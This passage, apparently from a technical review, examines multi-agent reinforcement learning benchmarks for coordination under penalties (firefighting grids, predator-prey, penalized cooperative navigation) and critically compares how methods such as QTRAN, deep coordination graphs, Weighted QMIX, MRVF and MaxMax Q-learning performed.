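*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) turns the climbing game into a task of many steps. Two agents, the firemen, move around a grid one cell at a time. At the start of each episode, one of 25 obstacles catches fire. The agents first have to visit a pickup area, where each automatically takes the first item it walks onto and keeps it for the rest of the episode. The items correspond to actions in the climbing game: an explosive device is A, a fire extinguisher is B and a fire blanket is C. Two explosives put the fire out most effectively, but the debris hits a partner who carries an extinguisher, while a blanket protects its holder.

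The episode ends when both agents stand next to the fire, and only then do they receive a shared reward, which depends on their two items:

| Items | Fixed | Partially stochastic | Fully stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two explosives | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 or 0.7 |
| Explosive and extinguisher | −1 | −1 | 0.2 or −1 |
| Two extinguishers | 0.6 | 1 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 1 (60%) or 0 (40%) |
| Explosive and blanket | 0 | 0 | 0.6 or −0.6 |
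| Two blankets | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 or 0 |

An extinguisher paired with a blanket gives an average reward of 0.5 or 0, depending on which agent holds which item. Agents with clashing items learned to stay away from the fire, which delayed the penalty. Palmer and colleagues therefore ended episodes after 10,000 steps with a reward of −1.

With fixed rewards, an agent should choose the explosive over the extinguisher if its partner chooses the explosive more than 47% of the time, which is almost the same threshold as in the climbing game. If the paired amounts in the fully stochastic version are equally likely, the average penalty for choosing an explosive and an extinguisher together is 0.4 instead of 1, so a comparison with the fixed version mixes the effect of noise with that of a smaller penalty.

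Palmer and colleagues built two layouts to test whether it matters if agents can see each other's choices. In the first, a 16 × 15 grid, both agents start in the same compartment and share a pickup area. Each agent takes on the colour of the item it picks up, so the one that chooses second can see its partner's choice and match it. In the second, a 53 × 53 grid, the agents choose in separate chambers and see only the 13 × 13 cells around them, so neither knows the other's choice when making its own, as in the climbing game.

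Ten civilians also add noise by wandering at random and blocking the agents' paths. They don't change the reward, but they change how long the agents take to earn it, and each step of delay cuts its value by 5%. If two agents with explosives lose ten steps in the crowd, their reward of 0.8 is worth only 0.48 when they choose, less than the 0.6 that two agents with extinguishers would earn without delay.

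### Discarding the episodes that went wrong

Palmer and colleagues propose *negative update intervals*, a method that uses the size of the reward to try to distinguish bad luck from a partner's mistakes. For each item, the agent keeps an interval of returns counted as normal when the team has coordinated. The interval starts as a single number, the highest return the item brought during an initial period of random play. Its lower end then gradually falls, but only after episodes with a return close to the highest. The agent learns from an episode only if the return clears a threshold based on this lower end and the item's recent returns. The aim is to keep the unlucky 0 from two extinguishers and discard the −1 from a clash, so that each item's estimate approaches its average in coordinated play.

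This works only if coordinated agents, even when unlucky, get higher rewards than agents whose choices clash. Palmer (2019), in *Independent Learning Approaches*, calls this a strong assumption. The game satisfies it, because two explosives never yield less than 0.7 and an agent with an explosive never receives more than 0.6 from any other combination. If two explosives yielded either 1.6 or 0, their average would still be 0.8, but an agent that received 0 could not tell from the reward whether it had been unlucky or its partner had chosen a blanket. The method also requires the programmer to specify that the choice of item is the decision that matters.

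The method can be very reliable where the assumption holds. In the payoff-table version, Palmer found two settings at which all 1,000 runs reached an optimum in every game tested, including the noisy climbing games, with both two and four agents. The method was less robust when Palmer made agents occasionally perform an action other than the one they had chosen. A lenient method with synchronized updates then did better in most of the games.

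### What the firemen learned

Palmer and colleagues trained 30 pairs of agents per setting, for 5,000 or 10,000 episodes each. They published most results as plots, so exact success rates are available for only a few settings.

With fixed rewards, sufficiently optimistic learners chose the explosives even in separate chambers. These were the lenient learners, the hysteretic learners with *h* = 0.5, and the learners that used negative update intervals. Hysteretic learners with *h* = 0.9, which are close to ordinary independent learners, settled on the blankets.

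Seeing the partner's choice helped the less optimistic learners most. With *h* at 0.7 or 0.9, many runs in the shared layout settled on two explosives under every reward setting, compared with only two of 180 runs in separate chambers. Some more optimistic learners reached the optimum more often in separate chambers, namely lenient learners with fixed or partially stochastic rewards and hysteretic learners with *h* = 0.5 and partially stochastic rewards. Palmer and colleagues do not explain why.

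Not all followers in the shared layout learned a general rule of matching the leader. Palmer and colleagues took followers trained with a leader that mostly chose the extinguisher and paired them with one that chose the explosive. Half of these followers switched to the explosive, and in the reverse test about half switched to the extinguisher. The rest had apparently learned only to make their usual partner's choice.

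Noisy rewards hurt optimistic learners. Hysteretic learners with *h* = 0.5 chose the extinguisher more often when its reward was stochastic. Lenient learners handled partially stochastic rewards in both layouts, but struggled with fully stochastic rewards in separate chambers. They also had limited success when civilians were added. Learners with negative update intervals mostly reached two explosives in every setting, apart from a couple of failed runs with fully stochastic rewards in separate chambers.

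These success counts somewhat overstate coordination, because Palmer and colleagues classified each run by its average reward over the last 1,000 episodes, leaving out every episode in which an explosive met an extinguisher. A pair could count as having found the optimum while still choosing mismatched equipment fairly often. With civilians in the way, the estimates for the extinguisher repeatedly overtook those for the explosive, causing long periods of miscoordination even among learners that later recovered.

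Such periods are difficult for lenient learners. If they stay lenient, lucky rewards mislead them. If their leniency wears off during one of these periods, they average the penalties into their value estimates, and relative overgeneralization returns. Palmer and colleagues made leniency wear off slowly, and the lenient learners had still not converged after 10,000 episodes, so their results partly reflect limited training.

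A delivery task in Palmer's thesis shows the effect of noise without a trap like the climbing game's. Two agents carry an object together to one of two drop zones. The first zone always gives a reward of 0.8. The second gives 1 with 60% probability and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.76. A hysteretic learner with *h* = 0.7 would value the second zone at about 0.81, almost the same as the first. In 40 runs, such learners settled on the better zone 42.5% of the time. A version that was less optimistic about the last steps before the reward did so 77.5% of the time, and lenient learners with the best setting did so every time.

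### Optimism as risk-seeking

These methods date from the 2000s and 2010s, and each applies optimism through its own rule of thumb. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from an explicit objective instead. For a single decision with possible rewards *r*, their main example replaces the average reward with

(1/β) log E[exp(β*r*)]

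where E is the average over the agents' choices and β, a positive number, sets the appetite for risk. When β is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. As β grows, high rewards dominate and the result approaches the maximum. The same value comes from imagining that the agents will act better than they currently do, and subtracting a penalty for how far the imagined policy departs from the real one.

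In the full definition, this optimism applies only to the agents' choices, while the environment's randomness is averaged as usual. The noisy climbing games require this distinction, because joint B would then be valued at its average of 7 rather than at a possible 14. But an independent learner sees only its reward, not its partner's action, so it can't tell whether a high reward came from cooperation or luck. Zhang and colleagues assume deterministic transitions when they derive their learning rule for independent agents, and the rule applies the exponential to each reward as it arrives. With noisy rewards, it would therefore be optimistic about luck as well.

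In the climbing game, this leaves only a narrow range for β. When each agent's partner chooses at random, β must exceed about 0.125 for both agents to rank A above C. If joint B gives a reward of either 14 or 0, the learning rule ranks it above joint A once β exceeds about 0.215. Even between those values, one of the two agents prefers B to A as long as its partner chooses at random.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small gridworld and a task in which two agents balance a ball on a table, but not on a noisy climbing game. In the gridworld, where they could calculate all values exactly, ordinary learners settled at a safe equilibrium and optimistic learners at the optimum. On the ball-balancing task, their best setting averaged 169.2 over ten seeds, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for independent Q-learning. The lead over hysteretic Q-learning is smaller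 than the typical variation between seeds, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. They also proved that a deterministic joint policy is a stopping point for their exact gradient method if and only if it is an equilibrium. A pair that has settled at the safe equilibrium can therefore stay there, although optimism may steer agents away from it beforehand.

A benchmark for coordination therefore needs at least one noisy variant, because with fixed rewards a learner can succeed by ignoring every bad outcome. The noise should leave the average payoffs unchanged, which the fully stochastic firefighting game probably fails to do. It should also occasionally give some poorer joint action a higher reward than the optimum's. The optimum's reward should vary too, preferably enough that a successful attempt to coordinate can yield a lower reward than a failed one. If that reward is fixed, a method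 can identify the best joint action by its steady reward, as FMQ does in the partially stochastic climbing game.

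## Predator-prey with a penalty for hunting alone

Predator-prey tasks place the two hunters from the opening example on a grid, where each agent can choose to attack whenever it comes near a prey. In the version that became standard, several well-known algorithms fail at smaller penalties than the payoff-table formula suggests, even though an agent can often see whether a partner is ready to attack, which should protect it from relative overgeneralization.

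### The first version: small grids and no catch action

Son and colleagues used predator-prey to compare QTRAN with VDN and QMIX on a multi-step task. Two predators chase one prey on a 5 × 5 grid, or four predators chase two prey on a 7 × 7 grid. The prey move at random. Each predator sees the 5 × 5 block of cells around it and can step in any of four directions or stand still.

A predator catches a prey by being in the right position, without taking a separate action. According to the main text, the prey must be within the predator's view, but according to the supplement, it must lie in one of the four compass directions. If two or more predators catch a prey on the same step, the team earns 1 and the prey reappears somewhere else. If only one does, the team loses P. Play continues for 100 steps.

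This rule penalizes a predator for waiting as well as for attacking. If it reaches the prey three steps before its partner and stays there, the team loses 3P before it earns anything. At P = 0.5, that loss is 1.5, which exceeds the reward of 1. The prey can also wander up to a lone predator, so predators must keep moving away from it to avoid all penalties.

Son and colleagues tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At 0.5, teams of two and four predators learned to catch prey with QTRAN, VDN and QMIX, though VDN and QMIX took longer. At the higher penalties, pairs trained with QTRAN still cooperated well, while pairs trained with VDN or QMIX coordinated only to a limited extent and mainly tried to avoid penalties. Teams of four trained with VDN or QMIX ran away from the prey at these penalties.

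QTRAN also did worse with four predators. At P = 1.5, its basic form, QTRAN-base, never reached a positive reward in 10 million training steps. A variant, QTRAN-alt, was still improving when training ended. QTRAN-alt keeps the sum of the agents' estimates closer to the joint value for poor joint actions, which makes the best joint action stand out more clearly.

The larger team had more joint actions to learn about (625 instead of 25) and two prey to choose between, so the penalty may not be the only reason it struggled. Son and colleagues ran no zero-penalty control that could show whether these other differences contributed.

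### The standard version

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) made the task larger and made catching an action that agents must choose. Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and each agent sees a 5 × 5 block centred on itself. An agent can move in four directions or stand still, and only when next to a prey can it try to catch it. It cannot enter an occupied cell. When two agents next to the same prey both choose to catch, the team earns 10, and the prey and both catchers leave the grid. If an agent tries alone, the team loses P. The episode ends after 200 steps, or earlier if no agents remain.

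The best possible return is 40, because each catch removes at least two of the eight agents, which limits the team to four catches. At least half the prey therefore survive. A team that never tries to catch prey earns exactly 0, since moving and waiting carry no penalty. This is the task's safe equilibrium, because an agent that attacks while the others abstain can only lose P. Unlike in the 2019 version, an agent can wait next to a prey for a partner without penalty.

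Böhmer and colleagues first varied the penalty P, with eight seeds per setting. They compared VDN with their own method, the deep coordination graph (DCG), which adds estimates for pairs of agents to VDN's estimates for single agents. The two methods did equally well at P = 0. VDN's results varied more between seeds as the penalty grew, and it failed completely from P = 1.5, while DCG kept reaching the optimum. The earlier experiments lacked a zero-penalty control. VDN's success at P = 0 rules out the explanation that its agents cannot find each other or that joint catches are too rare to learn from.

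At P = 2, independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX all finished with a return of 0. QTRAN learned the task but needed more experience than DCG. Two other methods that can represent the value of joint catches learned slowly: a coordination graph with separate parameters for every agent and pair, and a compressed estimate of the whole team's joint value. Some of these learners therefore need to be able to represent the right values, but that ability doesn't make learning fast.

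### Why failures begin at small penalties

For random exploration with six actions, a reward of 10 and a safe payoff of 0, the formula from the payoff tables gives a threshold of P = 10/(6 − 2) = 2.5. The threshold should strictly be higher, because an agent next to a prey cannot step into the prey's cell and so has at most five available actions. That raises the threshold to 10/3, or about 3.3, which is more than twice the penalty at which VDN failed.

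One reason is that the formula assumes a partner next to the same prey. If agents and prey were scattered at random over the grid, an agent next to a prey would have a partner beside the same prey at most 22% of the time. A partner acting at random would try to catch the prey on only a fifth of those occasions, so fewer than one attempt in twenty would succeed. With that success rate in the formula, a learner that treats all encounters alike would start avoiding the catch action at a penalty of about P = 0.5. A learner that fully accounts for a partner's presence would do so at about 3.3. The penalty at which VDN fails lies between these two values.

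An agent next to a prey can see whether another agent is also beside it, because all the cells around the prey fall inside the agent's 5 × 5 view. It cannot see partners further away, so it cannot tell whether waiting is worthwhile. It also has to learn that a visible partner matters. Early in training, agents attempt captures alone far more often than together, and a neural network tends to generalise the poor results of lone attempts to similar-looking situations.

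The agents have little time to learn the difference. Böhmer and colleagues lowered the exploration rate from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps, or 250 full-length episodes, and updated the network once per episode. Suppose the agents have already begun to avoid catching, so that a partner catches only when it explores. Even with a partner in place, catching then pays only while the exploration rate stays above a certain level, shown here for agents with five available actions:

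| Penalty P | Partner must catch more often than | Exploration rate must exceed | Training steps before it falls below that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 23% | 40,700 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 42% | 30,700 |
| 1.5 | 11.5% | 58% | 22,300 |
| 2 | 14.3% | 71% | 15,000 |
| 5 | 25% | impossible | 0 |

At P = 2, the network has about 75 episodes to learn that catching is worthwhile when a partner is near. After that, most new experience is evidence against catching. At P = 5, a partner acting at random catches too rarely, even at the start, for catching to be worthwhile, so the agents face the same trap as in a payoff table.

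The penalty sweep is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. A direct test would keep P fixed and lower the exploration rate more slowly. If VDN then succeeded at P = 1.5 or 2, the short exploration period would be the main cause of its earlier failure at those values.

### Estimating joint values: QTRAN and deep coordination graphs

QTRAN's unrestricted estimate of the joint value can be high for a joint catch even when lone attempts earn low rewards, but learning it takes a great deal of experience. This is because eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions, and learning the value of one joint action does not automatically improve the estimates for the others.

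A deep coordination graph splits the joint value into one estimate for each agent's action and one for each pair of actions by two connected agents. If all eight agents are connected, there are 28 pairs with 36 action combinations each, or 1,008 pair values in any situation. One shared network produces them all, so a successful catch by two agents also trains its estimates for the other pairs.

For two hunters at P = 2, pairwise values can represent the true rewards exactly. If each attempt to catch has a value of −2 and the pair gets a bonus of 14 when both attempt it, then a lone attempt is worth −2, a joint catch is worth −2 − 2 + 14 = 10, and no attempt is worth 0. VDN has no pairwise values, so it cannot include this bonus.

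Connected agents choose their actions by exchanging messages. For each action the receiver might take, a message gives the highest value that the sender's side of the graph could add in response. After several rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest total. The procedure is guaranteed to converge only if the graph has no loops, but Böhmer and colleagues found that it worked well on the fully connected graph.

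Removing connections made the method unreliable. Böhmer and colleagues also tried connecting the agents in a ring, a line or a star, which includes only seven or eight of the 28 possible pairs. With these graphs, some seeds came close to the optimum and others earned nothing, whereas every seed succeeded with the full graph. The researchers suggest that in the failed runs, all the early successful catches happened between unconnected agents. In this explanation, the graph could not represent the benefit of those catches, so the agents stopped trying, and the connected pairs never had a success to learn from.

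DCG agents exchange messages, so they also act on more information than VDN or QMIX agents. Böhmer and colleagues examined this advantage in a second task on a similar grid. There was no penalty for hunting alone, but a coin toss on each step decided whether a catch earned +1 or −1, and only an agent near a particular corner could see the result. DCG clearly beat the methods whose agents act separately, including QTRAN. Its lead in the main task may therefore come partly from shared information as well as from better value estimates. However, QTRAN agents learned the main task at P = 2 without exchanging messages, so shared information is not essential there.

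### Changing which errors matter: Weighted QMIX

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) keeps QMIX's restricted function but fits it differently. When fitting values, ordinary QMIX weights each joint action by how often it occurs, so many failed attempts outweigh a few successful ones. Weighted QMIX gives less weight to joint actions that look inferior.

On the version of the 8/−12 table with the extra 3 and 5, ordinary QMIX ranks A last because that gives the smaller error. Ranking A first gives the smaller error if errors on every joint action except joint A count for only a tenth as much. The best fit that ranks A first then has a total squared error of 41, compared with about 115 for the best fit that ranks A last.

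Those weights depend on which joint action is best, which is unknown in practice, so Rashid and colleagues tried two approximate rules for Weighted QMIX. The centrally weighted version gives full weight to the agents' current choice and to any joint action that appears to be better. The optimistically weighted version gives full weight to any joint action whose value the QMIX-style function currently underestimates. In predator-prey, all other joint actions had a weight of 0.1. Both versions also learn an unrestricted estimate of the joint value, as QTRAN does, and use it to calculate the target values for the QMIX-style function.

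At P = 2, both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN, without messages between agents. QMIX failed, as did MADDPG and MASAC, two policy-gradient methods whose central critics can represent any joint value. Weighted QMIX also failed when Rashid and colleagues removed either the weights or the unrestricted estimate. The failures of MADDPG, MASAC and the version without weights are consistent with the earlier argument that an accurate joint estimate is not enough by itself.

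Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that wrong guesses can undo the benefit of the weights. Both practical rules rely on the QMIX-style function whose errors they are meant to correct, so a poor joint action may receive full weight and the best one too little. Tao and colleagues give a payoff table on which the centrally weighted version cannot settle on the best joint action, no matter what value the lower weight takes.

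Huang and colleagues' own method, POW-QMIX, trains an additional network to identify joint actions that might be optimal and ignores errors on all the others. They tested it on an 8/−12 table in which joint C earns 7.9, almost as much as joint A. The method chose joint A, although its QMIX-style estimates for all nine joint actions lay between 7.90 and 8.00, and four of those actions are actually worth −12. Such errors don't change the choice as long as the best joint action has the highest estimate. Huang and colleagues also report that POW-QMIX outperformed earlier value-based methods on a "difficulty-enhanced" predator-prey task.

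### Why QPLEX fails despite its flexibility

QPLEX can represent any joint values, yet it also failed in Rashid and colleagues' test at P = 2. They took this as a sign that some value functions are hard to learn even when a method can represent them. Tao and colleagues later offered a more specific explanation.

QPLEX starts with the value of the joint action that the agents currently favour and subtracts an amount for each agent that departs from it. The amount is the difference between that agent's estimates for its favoured action and the action it takes, multiplied by a factor that depends on the whole joint action and cannot be negative. QPLEX can reproduce any payoff table as long as the agents favour the best joint action.

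Suppose that two hunters favour waiting. QPLEX cannot assign a joint catch a higher value than waiting, because it can only subtract from the value of waiting. The closest it can get is to reduce the factors for the joint catch to zero. The error on the joint catch reaches each agent's own estimate for catching only through those factors, so once they are zero, a successful catch raises the value of waiting instead of that estimate.

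Tao and colleagues call a joint action a *stable point* if training that starts from it can end there. They found tables on which QPLEX has three stable points, only one of them optimal. QMIX easily finds the optimum on one of these tables. The analysis shows how a method with no limits on what it can represent may still settle on a poor choice, but it covers only single decisions in which all joint actions occur equally often, so it does not prove that the same thing happened on the hunting grid.

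### Penalties of 2 and 5

Tao and colleagues returned to the eight-agent task in April 2026 with penalties of 0, 2 and 5. Every method performed well without a penalty. With one, most existing methods avoided catching prey and earned about 0. Weighted QMIX did adequately only at moderate penalties. Results for ResQ, which adds a negative correction to a QMIX-style function, fluctuated widely. Tao and colleagues' own method, MRVF, had the best results throughout, including at a penalty of 5.

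On the hunting grid, MRVF lets the agents revise their choices before they act. In the first round they might all decide to wait, which is worth 0. Each agent then receives the others' choices, and the method looks for a joint action that improves on them. As in the payoff tables, MRVF subtracts the earlier value and removes negative results, so only the joint catch has a positive value. The agents stop revising when another round brings no improvement.

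The agents relied more on revision as the penalty grew. The share of final decisions that came from the second round rose from 30% to nearly 50%, while the third round accounted for only about 5%. Performance fell when Tao and colleagues kept the extra rounds but stopped subtracting the earlier value, so exchanging choices was not enough by itself.

Even so, MRVF had an advantage over the other methods in the main comparison because only its agents know each other's provisional choices. That comparison left out deep coordination graphs, whose agents also exchange messages and which had solved the task at P = 2. It is therefore unclear how much better MRVF is than an older method with similar access to information. Tao and colleagues' complexity formulas also imply that, with three rounds and eight agents, MRVF needs roughly three times as much computation as QMIX.

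The results for QTRAN are harder to reconcile. It learned the task at P = 2 in both 2020 papers, but Tao and colleagues do not mention it among the exceptions to the general failure. Differences in tuning or training time could explain this. Böhmer and colleagues also found that QTRAN-base worked better than QTRAN-alt on their grid, while Son and colleagues had found the opposite with four predators. "QTRAN" can thus refer to different learners in different papers, as can "QMIX", which later researchers retuned on StarCraft with different results.

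### One name, several tasks

The name "predator-prey" is even less precise than the names of the algorithms. It also covers a continuous chase after a trained prey, and the two grid versions differ in almost every rule that affects difficulty:

| | 2019 version | Standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 2 and 1, or 4 and 2 | 8 and 8 |
| Grid | 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 | 10 × 10 |
| Reward for a joint catch | 1 | 10 |
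| Penalties tested | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2, and later 5 |
| Largest penalty relative to the reward | 150% | 20%, and later 50% |
| What counts as an attempt | Being in position | Choosing to catch |
| After a joint catch | The prey reappears | The prey and its catchers leave |
| Length of an episode | 100 steps | Up to 200 steps |
| Exploration rate falls over | 3 million steps | 50,000 steps |

The task's difficulty depends on both the penalty and the reward, but Rashid and colleagues describe the standard task by its penalty of 2 without stating the reward. A reader who assumed the 2019 reward of 1 would picture a much harder task, in which an attempt is worthwhile only if a partner catches more than 40% of the time, compared with 14% when the reward is 10.

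Versions with the same ratio of penalty to reward are still not comparable. At a ratio of 50%, VDN and QMIX succeeded on the small grids in 2019, but most existing methods failed on the large grid in 2026. VDN had already failed there at 15%. Partners are no easier to find on the small grids. When two predators are placed at random on a 5 × 5 grid, a predator next to the prey has a partner there at most 13% of the time, compared with 22% in the standard version. The exploration period may matter more, since it was 60 times as long in 2019, but no experiment has changed these features one at a time.

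Later descriptions of the task also change its rules. Tao and colleagues say they use the task from Böhmer and colleagues, but write that a predator must occupy the same cell as the prey to catch it. In the original, agents cannot enter occupied cells and can catch prey from a neighbouring cell. The results remain comparable if this is only a mistake in the description, but if the code requires both predators to enter the prey's cell, the task is a different coordination problem.

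Papers are also inconsistent about who receives the penalty. Tao and colleagues write in one place that agents are punished for capturing alone, and in another that the team receives the punishment. The difference matters more when the penalty is larger. If only the attacker were penalized, the partner would have to catch more than 17% of the time at P = 2 and more than 33% at P = 5, compared with 14% and 25% if the whole team were penalized.

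Finally, Böhmer and colleagues plot the mean return, while Rashid and colleagues and Tao and colleagues plot the median. Seeds on this task often end near either 40 or 0, so the choice can change the apparent result. If five of eight seeds reach 40 and three stay at 0, the mean is 25 and the median is 40. If only three reach 40, the mean is 15 and the median is 0. The number of seeds that learned to hunt together would be more informative than either figure.

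## Cooperative navigation with a penalty for arriving alone

In the penalized navigation task, as in the first grid version of predator-prey, the reward depends only on the agents' positions, so an agent that arrives early is penalized on every step until its partner joins it or it leaves.

The ordinary navigation task comes from the multi-agent particle environment, a simple two-dimensional physics simulation that Lowe and colleagues released in 2017 together with MADDPG. Disc-shaped agents, usually three, spread out to cover an equal number of landmarks. On each step the team loses reward in proportion to the distance between each landmark and the nearest agent, and loses a little more when agents collide. An agent that heads for an uncovered landmark usually raises the team's reward whatever its partners do, so agents have little reason to undervalue the best behaviour.

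Zhu and colleagues changed the reward so that it depends on joint arrival. Two discs share one target with a circle drawn around it, and on each step both agents receive one of three rewards:

| Position of the discs | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| Both touch the circle | R_in |
| Neither touches the circle | R_out |
| Only one touches the circle | R_out − P |

Each disc has a radius of 0.15 and the target circle has a radius of 0.25, so they touch when their centres are within 0.4 of each other. R_out is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. R_in is −3 times the distance from the target's centre to the nearer disc's centre, so it rises from −1.2 when that disc first touches the circle to 0 when the two centres coincide. The solo penalty P is 0.2 in the basic task and 0.5 in a harder version.

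All these rewards are zero or negative, but only the differences between them affect the agents' choice. Compared with staying outside, entering alone lowers the reward by P, and entering together raises it by up to 1.2. Two discs that enter together gain almost nothing at the rim and gradually more as they move further in, whereas a disc that enters alone incurs the full penalty on first contact.

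### What makes the task harder

The tipping-point formula for payoff tables gives a rough idea of what the penalty does. If the gain from a joint entry is R, entering pays when the partner is inside more than P/(R + 2P) of the time:

| Gain from joint entry | Tipping point at P = 0.2 | Tipping point at P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (a disc on the target) | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| 0.6 (nearer disc 0.2 away) | 20% | 31.3% |
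| 0 (both at the rim) | 50% | 50% |

In the standard particle environment, agents and landmarks start at random points in a square two units wide. A disc placed at random in that square touches the circle of a randomly placed target about 10.5% of the time. This rate is slightly below the lowest tipping point at P = 0.2 and less than half the lowest tipping point at P = 0.5. The basic task should therefore be a mild trap and the harder version a serious one. The estimate is crude because the formula treats a whole journey as one decision.

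The second way to set the difficulty is to change the circle's radius. Zhu and colleagues note that a smaller circle makes the task harder, but under their rule it also raises R_out, the payoff for staying outside. Reducing the radius from 0.25 to 0.15 raises R_out from −1.2 to −0.9, which cuts the largest possible gain from 1.2 to 0.9. It also shrinks the area in which a disc touches the circle by 44%. If an experiment varied only the radius, we could not tell whether learners failed because they met less often or because meeting was worth less. Keeping R_out fixed would separate the two effects.

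The third is the number of agents. If all the agents have to enter together, adding a third agent raises the lowest tipping point at P = 0.2 from 12.5% to 27.4%, a larger increase than raising the penalty to 0.5 produces. However, the published rule covers only two discs, and Zhu and colleagues do not say what happens when two of three are inside.

### Four variants

In the first variant, the two discs differ in size and speed. If both head straight for the target from the same distance, the faster one arrives first and receives the penalty, so it has to learn to wait outside.

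The second variant adds a safe target with a lower reward. Rewards are constant instead of depending on distance: 0 when both discs are at target A, −2.5 when both are at target B, and −3 otherwise. A disc entering A alone reduces the reward by a further 0.5, while entering B alone carries no extra penalty. If its partner always goes to one of the two targets, an agent should choose A when the partner chooses A more than 22% of the time. The safe equilibrium now has its own location, so researchers can distinguish a team that settled for it from one that learned nothing.

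The third is a two-stage cargo task. The discs can go straight to target A and receive −3 per step there, or visit target B first to collect cargo and then receive −0.5 per step at A. They receive −6 per step while they stay outside, and a further 0.5 is deducted if one enters alone. If the detour takes ten extra steps, the discs lose 30 in reward, which they recover after 12 steps at A with the cargo. Episodes last 50 steps to allow time for this.

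In the fourth, the target is a prey that moves faster than the two predators. Zhu and colleagues pre-trained the prey with MADDPG to escape and placed two obstacles in the area. The predators have to enter the circle around the prey together. P is 0.5, and the circle is larger, with a radius of 0.35. Unlike the prey on the grid, this one responds to its pursuers, so predators that approach together still have to catch it.

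### MaxMax Q-learning

Zhu and colleagues designed MaxMax Q-learning for independent learners that can observe where every agent ends up. If an agent enters the circle while its partner stays outside, an ordinary learner lowers its estimate of the value of entering, but a MaxMax learner also considers where the partner could have gone. Two neural networks use past experience to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of each coordinate of the next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The agent samples 15 possible next states within those bounds and adds the one that occurred. It uses a learned reward model to estimate the value of reaching each state, then updates its estimate for the action towards the highest of these values. The name refers to the two maximums in this calculation, one over next states and one over the agent's next actions.

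This adapts the optimism of distributed Q-learning to continuous movement, where an agent rarely experiences exactly the same situation twice. It has the same weakness, because the derivation assumes that only the partners' actions make the next state uncertain. The method also treats the state's coordinates as independent, so it may combine plausible values into a state that could never occur. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in an agent's estimates stays small if the best sampled state is close to the best reachable one. In one dimension, the expected distance to the nearest sample shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of samples, but in a state with many dimensions the number needed may grow exponentially. In practice, a few samples were enough. In the prey task, one sample did slightly worse than hysteretic learning, while three or more beat every other method.

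### Results over eight seeds

All the methods in the comparison train without a central critic. They are IDDPG, an ordinary independent learner for continuous actions; a hysteretic version of IDDPG; and I2Q, which is designed to learn which next state would follow if the partners acted ideally. Zhu and colleagues ran I2Q with both the original update schedule and their own. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, with random actions for the first 20,000.

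The table gives the average return, with an estimate in parentheses of how many of the eight runs ended up stuck outside the circle. The estimate is the count that best reproduces the published average and confidence interval, assuming a stuck run scores about −60, or about −57 in the prey task.

| Learner | P = 0.2 | P = 0.5 | Unequal discs, P = 0.2 | Fast prey, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMax | −15.7 (0) | −18.0 (0) | −17.6 (0) | −35.3 (0) |
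| Hysteretic | −19.1 (0) | −50.1 (6) | −28.2 (1) | −49.4 (5) |
| Independent | −30.9 (2) | −60.3 (8) | −45.8 (5) | −56.6 (8) |
| I2Q, new schedule | −33.2 (2) | −60.5 (8) | −60.3 (8) | −56.7 (8) |
| I2Q, original schedule | −51.2 (6) | −60.6 (8) | −60.5 (8) | −57.1 (8) |

The first two columns differ only in the penalty P, so they are the strongest evidence that the penalty matters. Raising P from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the hysteretic learner's result from −19.1 to −50.1, but lowered MaxMax's only from −15.7 to −18.0, and MaxMax's two confidence intervals overlap. The ordinary independent learner went from mostly succeeding to always failing.

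According to the reconstruction, two hysteretic runs at P = 0.5 scored about −19, as good as the average at the lower penalty, and six stayed outside. None scored near −50. The higher penalty made runs less likely to escape the trap but did not lower the scores of those that escaped.

Some of the failures have another cause. With the original schedule, I2Q began to solve the basic and two-target tasks and then got worse. Zhu and colleagues saw its value estimates rise rapidly and wrongly in some seeds, which they attribute to accumulating errors in its estimates of ideal next states. A learner that loses a solution this way may finish outside the circle without having undervalued joint entry.

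Different sizes and speeds lowered every method's average, though only slightly for MaxMax. Both versions of I2Q failed in every run, although the version with the new schedule had probably succeeded in six of eight runs with equal discs.

With three agents in the basic task, MaxMax averaged −34.8, the hysteretic learner −45.5 and the ordinary independent learner −60.1. Some of the independent learner's runs must have succeeded, because its confidence interval is ±17.1, compared with ±0.07 for the complete failure at P = 0.5, where the average was similar. These results don't fit the tipping-point formula, which had suggested that a third agent would be a bigger obstacle than the larger penalty. Perhaps two of the three agents were enough to earn the reward, or perhaps a formula for single decisions misses too much of the task.

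Three-agent scores are also hard to compare with two-agent scores. In the prey task, every baseline scored better with three predators than with two, yet Zhu and colleagues describe all the baselines as stuck in the three-predator version. MaxMax averaged −37.9 in that version, and the hysteretic learner averaged −46.2.

In the cargo task, the MaxMax and hysteretic learners first learned to go straight to target A. They then discovered the bonus and started visiting B, which temporarily lowered their returns. MaxMax recovered faster and finished with an average of −215 ± 60, but this confidence interval overlaps the hysteretic learner's −234 ± 53. The ordinary independent learner averaged −295, close to the −300 for staying outside throughout. Zhu and colleagues' claim that MaxMax overcomes relative overgeneralization in all the particle tasks is too strong for this one. Four failed runs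 and four that scored about −134 would produce MaxMax's average and interval, though some runs may still have been in the temporary decline when training ended.

### Scores that don't match the stated rules

According to the stated parameters, an episode in the basic task lasts 25 steps, so a pair that stays outside should score 25 × −1.2 = −30. The stuck learners scored about −60, which is lower than the −42.5 a pair would score if it incurred the larger penalty on every step.

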